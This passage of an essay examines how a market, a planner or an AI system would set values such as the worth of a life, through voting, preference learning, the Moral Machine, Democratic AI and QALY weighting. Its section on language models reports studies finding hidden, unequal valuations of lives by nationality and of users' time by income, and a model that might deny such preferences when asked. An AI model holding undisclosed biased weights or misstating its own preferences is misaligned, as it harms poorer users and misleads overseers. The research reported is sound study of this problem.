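Defenders of markets therefore think they don't need to specify an objective. Megger quotes Buchanan's remark that market organisation is "not a means toward the accomplishment of anything". On this view, people answer Hanley's question about lives by choosing how much safety to buy for themselves, and his question about suburbs by choosing whether to pay to live in one.

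Some advocates of planning reply that a planned economy could work in the same way. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) describes schemes in which people buy consumer goods with tokens that they can spend only once. Planners adjust the token prices by trial and error, as Lange proposed to do with shadow prices. If people will pay more for apples, relative to other goods, than apples cost to produce, planners order more of them.

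Nobody then has to rank apples against pears, which removes much of the ranking that Hayek thought a plan required. But planners must still decide how many tokens each person gets, and how much to spend on things that people do not buy individually, such as parks and defence. Dapprich and Greenwood say that socialists differ on how to distribute tokens, depending on their views of distributive justice. Governments in market economies face similar questions about taxes and public spending, though for a smaller share of the economy.

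### Whether markets are neutral

Suppose a village has 100 loaves and two households, one with $80 and the other with $20, and both spend everything on bread. The price settles at $1, so the first household gets 80 loaves and the second gets 20. Neither has to justify its appetite to anyone. But a planner would choose the same division by maximising

score = 80 × log(first household's loaves) + 20 × log(second household's loaves)

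Because of the logarithm, each extra loaf adds less than the one before. With equal weights, the planner would give each household 50 loaves. The market outcome is what a planner would choose if it gave the richer household four times the weight.

A defender of markets can answer that nobody chose those weights, just as a rule to prevent seven deaths does not express anyone's view of what a life is worth. That answer matters to people who object to an official ranking their needs, but it does not help the household with 20 loaves. Someone still has to decide whether that household's lack of money justifies so small a share.

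How much money people have also depends on laws that people chose. Parson points out that most countries create monopolies through intellectual property law to encourage invention. If a patented drug sells for $100 a dose and would sell for $10 without the patent, the length of the patent affects how many people can afford the drug now and perhaps how many new drugs companies develop. Supporters of markets disagree about such laws. Megger notes that some libertarian economists would limit or abolish intellectual property because knowledge is not scarce. The market cannot settle this disagreement, because people can trade only once the law has established what they own.

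Trade can also have externalities, such as smoke from the distillery that bothers the congregation. Ordinary competition hurts outsiders as well. When an American firm buys imported steel, an American steelmaker loses a sale. Economists usually count the smoke as an external cost but not the lost sale, because the buyer's saving offsets the steelmaker's loss. This convention is sensible, but it assumes that a dollar means as much to the buyer as to the steelmaker.

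In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's alternative to planning was a rational framework for competition, not laissez-faire. He wanted government to follow "rules fixed and announced beforehand". Writing rules about property and smoke involves value judgements, but far fewer than a single plan would, and a society does not have to make new ones whenever steel runs short. Hayek thought that majorities could truly agree on general rules of this kind, as they do in civil law. This is a strong argument that markets require less agreement than planning, but it does not show that they are neutral.

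Defenders add that real markets should be compared with real governments. A tax that would correct an external cost in theory has to pass through a legislature where the steel industry has influence. Hanley says that the steel tariff helped steel producers but did net economic harm, and such cases are a good reason for caution. But to find net harm, he has to weigh the producers' gains against everyone else's losses, so he is judging the politicians by an objective, presumably the total in dollars. Anyone who claims that markets do better than planners needs some standard like this, which is hard to reconcile with Buchanan's view that markets are not a means to anything.

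### Taking the ends as given

Market economists have recently preferred not to argue about ends. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that computing power cannot replace discovery through market competition. In an extract reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, they call this a question of whether a system can achieve its stated ends, "not a dispute over the ends of technosocialism". Boettke, Candela and Truitt, in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, also decline to debate socialists' aims, which they list as health care, education, jobs, housing, secure retirement and a clean environment for all.

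This keeps the argument within economics, but it drops Hayek's point from 1944. Those six aims do not amount to an objective until someone decides how much housing to give up for cleaner air. Megger quotes a different passage from the 2023 paper, in which Boettke and Candela describe the economic task as finding means for an "undefined set of ends". That is much closer to Hayek and hard to reconcile with taking the ends as given.

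Some advocates of planning doubt that a plan needs a single ranking. Allin Cottrell and Paul Cockshott, whose work Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies* criticises, point out that a butterfly looking for nectar seems to balance costs and benefits without maximising any one number. They suggest that artificial neural networks could plan an economy in the same way. Perhaps they could, but a network that sent steel to tractors instead of hospital beds would still have traded one against the other, and it would be harder to find out at what rate. A planner must also weigh the interests of many people, while the butterfly weighs only its own.

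### A planner that only adjusts prices

Parson's preferred design, "Pigovian Max", is a compromise between markets and planning that corrects market prices with taxes and subsidies. Max would tell the buyer and seller the amount of each correction in advance, then apply it at the point of sale. Fossil fuels would cost more, while health services and the spread of knowledge would receive subsidies.

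This planner avoids many value judgements. It sets no production targets and does not have to decide whether oak is better used for pews or casks. But it needs a weight, w, on a life as soon as it taxes a deadly pollutant. Suppose every 1,000 tonnes of the pollutant cause one death. If w is $4 million, the tax is $4,000 a tonne, and if w is $9 million, it is $9,000. A factory that would have to spend $6,000 a tonne to cut its emissions will keep polluting under the lower tax and stop under the higher one.

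The planner must also decide how quickly to act. Parson notes that driving a harmful fuel out of use at once would make the equipment built for it worthless, while a gradual tax would let the damage continue. Choosing a pace means weighing the owners and workers who lose now against the people the fuel would harm in the meantime.

Dividing the gains from each trade also involves value judgements. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a chair that the seller would sell for as little as $60, and making it does $15 of damage to other people. That leaves $25 to share. Parson suggests that Max could split this equally, or in the proportions the two would have reached on their own, and could take part of it as tax. An equal split rests on a view about fairness, and keeping the original proportions favours whoever had the stronger bargaining position. Parson also assumes that some acceptable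 system outside Max provides an income for people without work. That system would largely determine how much each person's wants counted in the prices that Max adjusts.

Pigovian Max still meets Hayek's objection better than a planner with production targets does, because it needs common values only for the effects that market prices leave out. This advantage shrinks as Max counts more effects. A legislature could debate a dozen pollutants one by one, but if Max also taxed minor harms such as rude managers and ugly front gardens, it would need a ranking of almost everything.

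Max's objective would also be exposed to the politicians Hanley describes. Parson considers capture the biggest risk to it, because anyone who could shift the objective slightly might gain enormous wealth or reshape society. As a partial remedy, he would let the political process set only his four parameters, which are too blunt to favour a single firm. But he admits that many technical and obscure steps lie between those parameters and the tax on a particular product, and a steel company would lobby to influence those steps.

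## The view that the public should set the values, directly or through a system that learns from them

Hayek thought that no parliament could agree on a complete ranking of everyone's needs. Parson would ask a parliament to agree only on his four parameters, such as the discount rate and the aversion to inequality, and Max would calculate what these imply for steel and hospital beds. A legislature could write the numbers into law and revise them from time to time, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly selected citizens could choose them. Parson can even imagine leaving them to an expert agency, as long as the legislature first sets the agency's aims.

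Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, gives a more general reason to involve the public. An AI system maximises one measurable objective, while people have many objectives that conflict, so almost every system creates winners and losers. For example, a bank's system may lend to everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above a cut-off. Better predictions help the bank to apply the cut-off, but they cannot show whether it should be 80 or 95 per cent. Kasy wants democratic control of data and computing power as well as of objectives. Otherwise, whoever owned the machines could ignore a public vote on the objective and pursue a different one.

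On this view, if a planner will value a life at $9 million, the people who have to live with the results are entitled to a say in that figure, even if they aren't experts. An economist with excellent wage data can inform their decision but has no special right to make it. Those who wanted $15 million can accept the outcome because they had a vote and can try again at the next revision.

### Voting on parameters

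Voting works best on one number at a time. Suppose five jurors would set the weight on a life at $3 million, $5 million, $8 million, $12 million and $20 million, and each prefers figures closer to their own. The middle figure, $8 million, beats every alternative, because three jurors prefer it to anything higher and three prefer it to anything lower. Hayek's deadlock between housing, defence and farming cannot arise here, since all the options are points on a single scale.

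Setting several numbers at once is harder. For example, three jurors considering the programme that costs $60 million now and prevents ten deaths fifty years from now might disagree about both how much weight to give a life and how much each year should count compared with the year before.

| Juror | Weight on a life | Each year counts for | Break-even weight | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12 million | 99% | $9.9 million | Approve |
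| Second | $12 million | 95% | $78 million | Reject |
| Third | $5 million | 99% | $9.9 million | Reject |

A majority wants a weight of $12 million, and a different majority wants 99 per cent. With those parameters the planner approves the programme, although two of the three jurors would reject it. Arrow's theorem concerns a related difficulty in combining people's rankings. It seems sensible for the jurors to ask to see what the parameters imply before fixing them. But the more they adjust the numbers to get the projects they like, the closer they come to voting on projects. Parson wanted few parameters partly to prevent that.

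### Who else might set the numbers

Parson's other reason for having voters set the four parameters is to prevent capture. But a steel company can lower its tax without changing them, by influencing the technical steps used to calculate the tax. With a weight of $9 million on a life, Max's tax on a pollutant that causes one death per 1,000 tonnes was $9,000 a tonne. If the company persuades Max's engineers that it takes 2,000 tonnes to cause a death, the tax falls to $4,500 a tonne. A steelworks that emits 10,000 tonnes a year then saves $45 million a year.

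Parson adds that such influence might be hard to notice, because Max would look like a neutral machine. He asks for as much openness as possible in its design and training, and for explanations, independent review, and correction or compensation for people it harms. These precautions would help most with factual questions. A reviewer can check the number of tonnes per death against medical evidence, but has no similar evidence for checking a discount rate that the legislature raised after heavy lobbying.

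Regular revision lets the public correct a bad choice, but it also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the values. The American distributional weights lasted little more than a year. A planner whose discount rate changed that often might start a dam under one government and abandon it half-built under the next.

### Learning what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that a machine should try to satisfy human preferences rather than a finished objective. It would start out unsure what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as evidence about them.

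The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to consult people. Suppose a planner assigns a 70 per cent chance that a dam is worth 100 to the people affected, and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −150 because they love the valley. Building it at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. If the planner can ask first without losing anything, and people answer correctly, it builds only when the dam is good for them, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 100 = 70. For the same reason, it should stop when people tell it to. A planner that was certain about the dam would expect to gain nothing by asking, even if it was wrong.

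Under Parson's proposal, the public would vote on how to add up people's welfare, and personal AI assistants would learn each person's considered interests. For instance, someone may buy a third drink every Friday and tell the assistant every Saturday that he regrets it. Max could charge more for the third drink and put the extra money towards his pension or health care. This would give his stated regret priority over his choice to buy the drink, which may well be right, but his purchases alone do not support it.

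The usual method of inference assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them but make random mistakes. In the version that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common, the probability of a choice c is proportional to

exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the expected utility of the choice to the person and β measures how reliably they choose. If β is 0, people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

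Suppose a worker can earn $1,000 a year more by taking a job with an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000. A planner thinks the worker is equally likely to value his safety at $5 million or $15 million per statistical life. At $5 million the risk costs him $500, so taking the job leaves him $500 better off. At $15 million it costs him $1,500 and leaves him $500 worse off. If workers pick the better option about 73 per cent of the time when the difference is $500, a refusal is 2.7 times as likely from someone with the higher value. One refusal therefore raises the probability of $15 million from 50 to 73 per cent. If three workers known to have the same values all refuse, the probability rises to 95 per cent.

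### Why choices do not settle the values behind them

The formula multiplies β by U, and choices reveal only the product. Someone with strong feelings who chooses carelessly can therefore behave just like someone with weaker feelings who chooses carefully. This hardly matters for predicting what either will do, but it matters a great deal when a planner adds up their utilities. If the planner assumes that everyone is equally careful, it will give more weight to the careful person than to the careless one, even if their feelings are equally strong. This is the problem that troubled Robbins, because choices don't provide a common scale for comparing the two people's utilities.

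Changing the sign of both β and U also leaves every prediction the same. The worker who refuses the dangerous job might value his life and choose fairly well, or he might want to die and choose badly. The second explanation is implausible, but the data cannot exclude it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations does not exclude it either. To rule it out, the designer has to add an assumption about how people make mistakes.

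Designers can make reasonable assumptions about people's errors, because psychologists have documented many common ones. People misjudge very small and very large probabilities, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and let the wording of a choice affect their decision. A designer could build these errors into the model, but might miss others. Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the system could learn people's errors along with their preferences, but it would then again have to tell the two apart. Mistaken beliefs about risk would distort such a system's estimates just as they distort those of wage studies.

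Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, like Buchanan, doubt that people have a complete set of preferences before they have to choose. They think people often construct a preference from reasons and values that may not fit on one scale. Someone who has never compared a hospice with a park may give a different answer after an hour's discussion, and the first answer may not have reflected any existing preference. Asking people also gives them a reason to exaggerate. If a family knows that Max will tax noise according to how much neighbours say they mind it, the family loses nothing by complaining loudly and may get a quieter street.

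They conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected, not a sum of inferred preferences. For a planner, this would move the choice of values back towards politics. That is reasonable, because people can argue with a proposed standard but may never learn what a system has inferred about them.

### Forty million answers about self-driving cars

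In the Moral Machine, an online game that ran from 2016, researchers asked the public directly whose lives should count for more. In each session, a player saw 13 scenes in which a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone, and decided which of two groups the car should spare. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that players made 39.61 million decisions in 233 countries and territories.

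Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means that in a straight choice between the two they spared the young about three times in four. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

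Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their players' answers and found three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a Southern cluster of largely Latin American countries. Players in countries with greater economic inequality also distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. A global average therefore depends on who played. These countries each had between 101 and 448,125 respondents, all of whom chose to take part, so the sample probably leans towards people who like technology.

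Even a perfect sample would not give a planner a weight. The gap of 49 points measures how often players favoured the young, not how many old people they would let die to save one child. If everyone valued a child's life just 1 per cent more than a pensioner's, they would all spare the child in a straight choice, and the gap would be 100 points.

The survey's results also conflict with official guidance. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving said that any distinction by personal features such as age should be prohibited. Awad and colleagues did not think governments had to follow public opinion, but they warned that officials who refuse to favour children should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices one.

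Later researchers have mostly used such answers as one input among several. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* counted how often each of the 51,122 players who had answered all 13 scenes followed the principles of several ethical theories. It left out social status, sex and fitness because the theories do not distinguish people by them. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes "hybrid" methods that combine ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* proposes a process in which public attitudes and moral principles can each correct the other.

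People's answers also depend on the question they are asked. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a survey in which people preferred a self-driving car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not this produced the most well-being. The Moral Machine had told players exactly who would die, which no real car could know. A planner is in much the same position as a real car, since it usually chooses between programmes that slightly change many people's risks.

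### A rule designed to win votes

A designer can let people live under a rule and vote on it, instead of asking them for their values. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this with a four-player game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Each player decided how many coins to put in a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players.

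The team compared an AI-designed rule with three established ones. Suppose the richest player starts with 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others each start with 4 and put in all 4. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the established rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Pays according to | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing; equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
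| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

To design its own rule, the team trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. A second AI system then tried out rules on these simulated players and learned which would win the most votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. A rule's chance of being used in the bonus rounds equalled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

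| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule trained on perfectly rational players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The AI's narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it got 47.4 per cent of the vote against that rule, which was too close to tell which was more popular.

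Like its closest rival, the learned rule paid people according to the share of their own coins that they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Koster and colleagues see this as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum. The distributional weights behind the rule came partly from the simulated voters. Earlier games had shown that people's votes depended most on their payout relative to the coins they started with, and the team built this into the simulation. A coin therefore counted five times as much towards the vote of a player who started with 2 coins as towards that of a player who started with 10.

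*Deep mechanism design* explains that when all players started with the same number of coins, the AI learned to reward contributions more generously than the libertarian rule does, presumably because this helped players discover sooner that contributing benefited them. The AI's rule won more votes than the libertarian one. When players started with unequal amounts, the libertarian rule increased the inequality, so the worse-off majority disliked it.

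Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system built to win votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding protections for minorities to its objective. They also say that their results do not support "AI government" and that elected people should decide whether to adopt a policy. In their game, the rich player was partly protected by being able to stop contributing. When the rule trained on rational players paid mainly the other three, the rich player soon stopped, which left everyone worse off. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people too ill to work, would not have that protection, and might also fare badly under the winning rule, which pays almost nothing to people who contribute little.

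### Exchange rates in language models

A planner built on a language model might come with values that nobody voted for. Developers train such models on human writing and human ratings of their answers, without specifying what a life in each country is worth. Researchers have tried to measure the resulting values.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly gave models two descriptions of the world and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the options and recorded how often a model picked each one. They then gave every outcome a utility that predicted these choices as well as possible. When the outcome was a number of lives, N, in a particular country, they fitted the curve

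U(N) = a × ln N + b

Here a measures how quickly utility rises with the number of lives, and b differs between countries. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is e raised to the power (difference in b ÷ a). For example, if the difference is 2.3 and a is 1, the rate is about 10.

The study found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, treated about 10 American lives as equivalent to one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. The same model might deny any preference between countries if asked directly. Such a result is a good reason to inspect a model before giving it any role in budgeting.

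But a rate of 10 can come from a weak preference for one nationality. If a is 0.2 instead of 1, a difference in b of only 0.46 gives the same rate. The model may have a slight tendency to pick "Japan" and respond little to the numbers, and the division turns this into ten lives for one. The curve is also a poor guide for a planner because it assigns the same gain to 9 additional survivors (from 1 to 10) as to 900 (from 100 to 1,000). And a model that picks "A" in a questionnaire may choose differently when it allocates real money.

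Mazeika and colleagues suggest retraining models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced political bias in one model. However, they simulated the citizens using profiles from US census data, so no real citizens deliberated or voted.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such values stay the same when a model does different tasks. They asked five models similar questions, either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices, including those from a separate test on opinions about countries. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, so saving a life still ranked above receiving money. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank in at least one comparison. For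 the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the smallest.

The rate between money and human life varied by a median factor of 1.89. That would be enough to reverse the original choice between the safety programme and the investment, which depended on whether a life was worth more than $6 million. A model's implied value for a life could be $5 million when it writes a school essay and almost $9.5 million when it writes a news article. Trhlik and colleagues used only English prompts and did not establish whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions of what a user expected. Either would be a problem for a planner, because its budget would depend on how someone described the task.

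He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They posed the question for users in 193 countries, with offers from $1 to $25, and estimated the amount at which each model switched from no to yes. That amount averaged $12.20 across the models for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. For one model, GLM-5.2, it was $6.30 for users in Europe and $1.10 for users in Africa.

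For two of the models, average income explained more than 80 per cent of the differences between countries. These models had in effect reproduced the willingness-to-pay approach, in which an hour is worth less to someone who earns less. An assistant that negotiates this way will get poorer users worse deals. Other results were much less stable. Mistral Large 3 gave different amounts for different countries under two wordings of the question, but under a third it gave the maximum, $25, for all 193. He and colleagues take no position on which pattern would be fair. Their results also differ from those for GPT-4o, which gave low values for American lives, whereas the models in their study mostly gave high values for the time of users in rich countries. If a planner took its weights from language models, whoever chose the model, the question and the wording would be setting the values.

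### From public opinion to a planner's weights

Public answers need some correction before a planner uses them, and each correction requires a judgement. Framing effects are the easiest to correct. A jury might approve a rule that "saves 200 of 600 people" but reject the same rule when told that 400 will die. The jurors would presumably want to resolve the inconsistency, so organisers can show them both descriptions and let them reconsider. If they still disagree with one another, they will have to vote.

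Prejudice is harder to deal with, because people may stand by it after reflection. Players of the Moral Machine favoured children over pensioners and executives over homeless people. Many who think the first preference might be defensible would want a planner to ignore the second. They cannot justify this by saying that the preference for executives was weaker, because in a more snobbish country it might be stronger. They need a reason why status should not count, and a survey cannot supply one. Parson points out that markets already reward and penalise people for things that have nothing to do with their work. Max could reduce this, or could apply the majority's dislikes to every purchase an unpopular person makes, which Parson compares to a Twitter mob with official powers.

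The usual protection for minorities is a limit that ordinary votes cannot remove, such as a constitutional right, which a planner can treat as a constraint. Most countries let a large majority write these limits, so minorities still depend partly on the majority for protection. But people often agree to general protections when they do not know whether they will be in the minority, and they would find it harder to agree once a particular plan shows who would lose.

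People who are absent cannot make even that bargain. Foreigners and children usually have no vote, though a planner can ask them what they want. Future people cannot answer a survey or make choices for a system to learn from, but today's voters would set the discount rate that applies to them. If a jury decides that each year should count for 95 per cent of the year before instead of 99 per cent, the weight of a death a century from now falls from 37 per cent of a present death to 0.6 per cent. The jurors would probably not live to experience the result. A legislature could appoint a representative for people who will be alive in 2126, but the representative would have to guess what they will want.

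## Whether the value of a life should vary with age or productivity

Players of the Moral Machine usually spared the young, but a planner with a limited health budget has to decide how much more, if at all, a younger person's life should count. It also has to decide whether productivity should matter, a question Hanley raised.

Suppose the budget will pay for only one of three programmes.

- Programme A saves 100 people aged 70, each with 10 years left to live.
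- Programme B saves 40 people aged 30, each with 50 years left.
- Programme C saves 40 people like those in B who will never do paid work.

The table below scores the programmes in five ways. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a life-year multiplied by a score for health, from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). The people in A are all retired and have a health score of 0.8. Those in B have a score of 0.9, and each would earn $50,000 a year until 65. Those in C have a score of 0.5 because of a disability that also keeps them out of paid work. The earnings row discounts later income by 3 per cent a year.

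| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 100 | 40 | 40 | A, then B and C |
| Life-years | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | B and C, then A |
| QALYs | 800 | 1,800 | 1,000 | B, then C, then A |
| Lifetime earnings | $0 | $43 million | $0 | B, then A and C |
| Years lived in the next five | 500 | 200 | 200 | A, then B and C |

Switching from lives to life-years moves A from first place to last. B ranks ahead of C on both QALYs and earnings, although the two programmes save the same number of people for the same number of years. The five-year limit puts A first again because everyone in the example would survive at least five years, which makes the last row five times the first.

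Programmes A and B tie if saving one 30-year-old counts as much as saving 2.5 people aged 70. Counting lives gives a 30-year-old the same weight as a 70-year-old, while counting life-years gives the 30-year-old five times the weight.

### The human-capital method

The earnings row uses the human-capital method, which gives each person in B a value of about $1.07 million. This figure is useful to a planner whose objective is to raise output, because the economy loses roughly that much production if the person dies.

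Courts also use lost earnings to compensate families. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a US federal fund paid victims' families between $250,000 and $7.1 million, depending largely on the victims' earnings. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, later concluded that any future fund should pay every family the same. But even if the unequal payments were right, they were based on dependants' financial losses. A planner deciding whom to protect also has to consider what the victims themselves would lose.

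Some economists used a version that also subtracted what a person would consume, so saving the retired people in programme A would count as a loss instead of zero. If each person in A would consume $20,000 a year, the programme would score about minus $17 million, and the planner would pay to avoid saving them.

The omission of unpaid work is easier to correct. If the people in C were healthy and stayed at home to look after relatives, the planner could value that work at the cost of hiring a replacement. At $30,000 a year until 65, C would score about $26 million. This change would not raise the value assigned to someone too disabled to do paid or unpaid work, and it would still rank a well-paid lawyer above a nurse.

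A deeper objection is that people want goods in order to live well, so an objective that values people only as a means of making goods has the relationship backwards. If w in the earlier formula, Y + wL, is only the output that the person would have produced, both terms measure output, and staying alive has no value of its own.

A planner that rejects the method can still take account of what people do. If each person in B were a doctor who would save two further lives that nobody else could save, B would prevent 120 deaths in all and rank above A on a simple count of lives. The doctors' work would count because it saves patients, regardless of what the doctors earn.

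### Counting lives or years

The case for giving every life the same value is that each person has only one. A woman of 70 who dies loses everything she has left, just as a man of 30 does, and the state should not tell her that she matters less. Officials also have no reason to investigate anyone's prospects if every life has the same value.

But saving a life always means postponing a death, and this rule doesn't account for how long. A treatment that gave 100 dying patients one more week would score 100 against programme B's 40. Most people who favour equal value would refuse to count the extra week as a life saved. Once they set a minimum, such as a year, they have accepted that length matters, and they need to explain why it stops mattering beyond that minimum.

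Counting life-years avoids this problem because it measures the time a rescue gives people. The strongest objection is that the rule also favours people who already have better prospects. In most countries, poorer people die younger. If a planner had to choose between two groups of 40 people aged 30, one from a poor district with 40 years left each and one from a rich district with 50, it would save the rich group first, because that would save 2,000 life-years instead of 1,600. The gap in life expectancy that decided the choice would be an injustice that the planner might have helped to cause.

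The ranking of A and B also depends on how much the planner discounts future years. At 3 per cent a year, B still ranks higher, with about 1,029 discounted life-years to A's 853. At 5 per cent, A ranks higher, with 772 to B's 730, because most of B's benefit arrives decades from now.

### QALYs and disability

QALYs let a planner compare treatments that extend life with treatments that improve it. Researchers may ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. If the average answer is five years, the condition gets a score of 0.5. A hip operation that raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years is worth two QALYs, as much as two extra years in full health.

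Saving someone in C yields 25 QALYs and saving someone in B yields 45. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because a disabled person first has the disability and then has a weaker claim to rescue as a result. US officials and legislators have taken this objection seriously. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's first plan for ranking treatments under Medicaid, saying that its ratings undervalued disabled people's lives. In 2010 Congress prohibited Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

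Giving everyone a score of 1 would create a different problem. Curing the disability of someone in C would then count as no gain, even though that person might want the cure very much. Some analysts therefore count every added year of life at full value, whatever the person's health, and use the health scores only for improvements in quality. This treats B and C alike and still gives credit for a cure. But it is somewhat inconsistent, because a drug that adds a year at a score of 0.5 gets as much credit as one that adds a year in full health, even when a patient choosing between them would clearly prefer the second.

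Part of this dispute is about the scores. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than others would. If the people in C rated theirs at 0.8, their programme would be worth 1,600 QALYs instead of 1,000. If the true score were below 0.4, C would rank below A. Better surveys can make the scores more accurate, but they can't show that someone who really is in worse health has less claim to be saved.

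### Fair innings

The British health economist Alan Williams thought that a planner should also consider how much life people have already had. In 1997, when he was nearly 70, he defended the idea that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of life in reasonable health. On this view, death at 80 is still a loss, but it is less unfair than death at 30, which falls far short of that span.

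A strict version of the fair innings argument might set the span at 70 years and count only years gained before that age. Programme A would then score 0, while B and C would each score 1,600. This matches the life-year ranking, but the two rules can give different rankings. If a 70-year-old has 20 years left and a 30-year-old with an incurable disease has 15, counting life-years favours the older person, while the fair innings argument favours the younger one.

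Williams measured the innings in QALYs and wanted weights that change gradually with a person's expected lifetime total. That could reverse the ranking of B and C. If the people in C have been disabled since birth, they would reach only 40 QALYs by the age of 80, compared with 72 for those in B. A planner that gave the QALYs in C 1.8 times the usual weight would value the two programmes equally, and any higher weight would put C first. The fair innings argument can therefore also answer the double jeopardy complaint, although it is best known for disadvantaging the old.

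The main difficulty with the fair innings argument is that the years someone has already lived do not make their death any less bad for them. The argument also has consequences that few of its supporters want. Women live longer than men on average, so a planner that applies it consistently should favour men. Williams addressed this implication in a 2005 paper with Aki Tsuchiya, in which they asked whether men were being treated inequitably.

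### Age weights in the Global Burden of Disease

The first Global Burden of Disease study, in the 1990s, measured how many years of healthy life each disease destroys, and it counted some ages for more than others. It gave a year lived at age x the weight

0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

which rises to about 1.52 at age 25 and then falls to about 0.71 at 70. Applied to the example, the weights reduce programme A from 1,000 life-years to about 620 and leave B at about 2,040. One 30-year-old then counts for roughly eight 70-year-olds.

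Christopher Murray, who developed the measure, defended the weights by pointing out that young and old people depend on adults in between. He did not want to weight people by what they earned. But if care of dependants is the reason for the weights, a parent of 30 should count for more than a childless person of 30. Murray could also say that the weights favour stages of life rather than groups of people, since anyone who lives long enough passes through every stage, but people who die young do not. In 1997 the health economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson judged the implications of the weights unacceptable.

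Williams's argument also conflicts with these weights on how to value children's years. A child of 5 has had less life than almost anyone, but the formula gives a year at that age less than half the weight of a year at 25. The study's 2010 edition dropped both the age weights and discounting. Every year of life has counted equally since then, which is easier to explain but is also a value judgement.

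### What people would pay at different ages

People's own willingness to pay for safety may not follow any of these rules. Older people have fewer years to lose, but they may have more savings and fewer other things to spend them on. Young adults have many years to lose but often little money to spend. Wage studies tend to find that the value of a statistical life (VSL) peaks in middle age.

In a study published in 2002, Alan Krupnick and colleagues asked 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario, aged 40 to 75, what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The amount did not change with age until 70 and was about 30 per cent lower after that. People in poor physical health would pay as much as healthy people, which makes it harder to derive QALYs from willingness to pay.

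The same people may answer very differently when asked whom the government should save. Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney put such choices to Americans in a survey published in 1994. The median respondent judged saving one 20-year-old to be as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. A planner that used the Ontario payments would choose programme A, because a 30 per cent discount implies a ratio of only about 1.4, while one that used something like the American survey results would choose B. A person can, without contradiction, pay a lot for their own safety at 70 and think that the state should rescue a younger person first.

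### The senior death discount

Several governments have given older people's lives a lower value. Resources' *Mortality Risk Valuation and Age* reports that in 2000 Canada used a VSL 25 per cent lower for people over 65. In 2001 the European Commission recommended a value that declines with age, and later used a fixed sum per life-year, which makes the value of a life proportional to the years remaining.

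The US Environmental Protection Agency also varied the value of a life by age in its analysis of Clear Skies, a George W. Bush administration proposal to cut pollution from power plants. According to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003), it valued preventing the death of someone over 70 at $2.3 million and of anyone younger at $3.7 million. The Federalist Society says the agency also published a version that valued lives at $6.1 million regardless of age.

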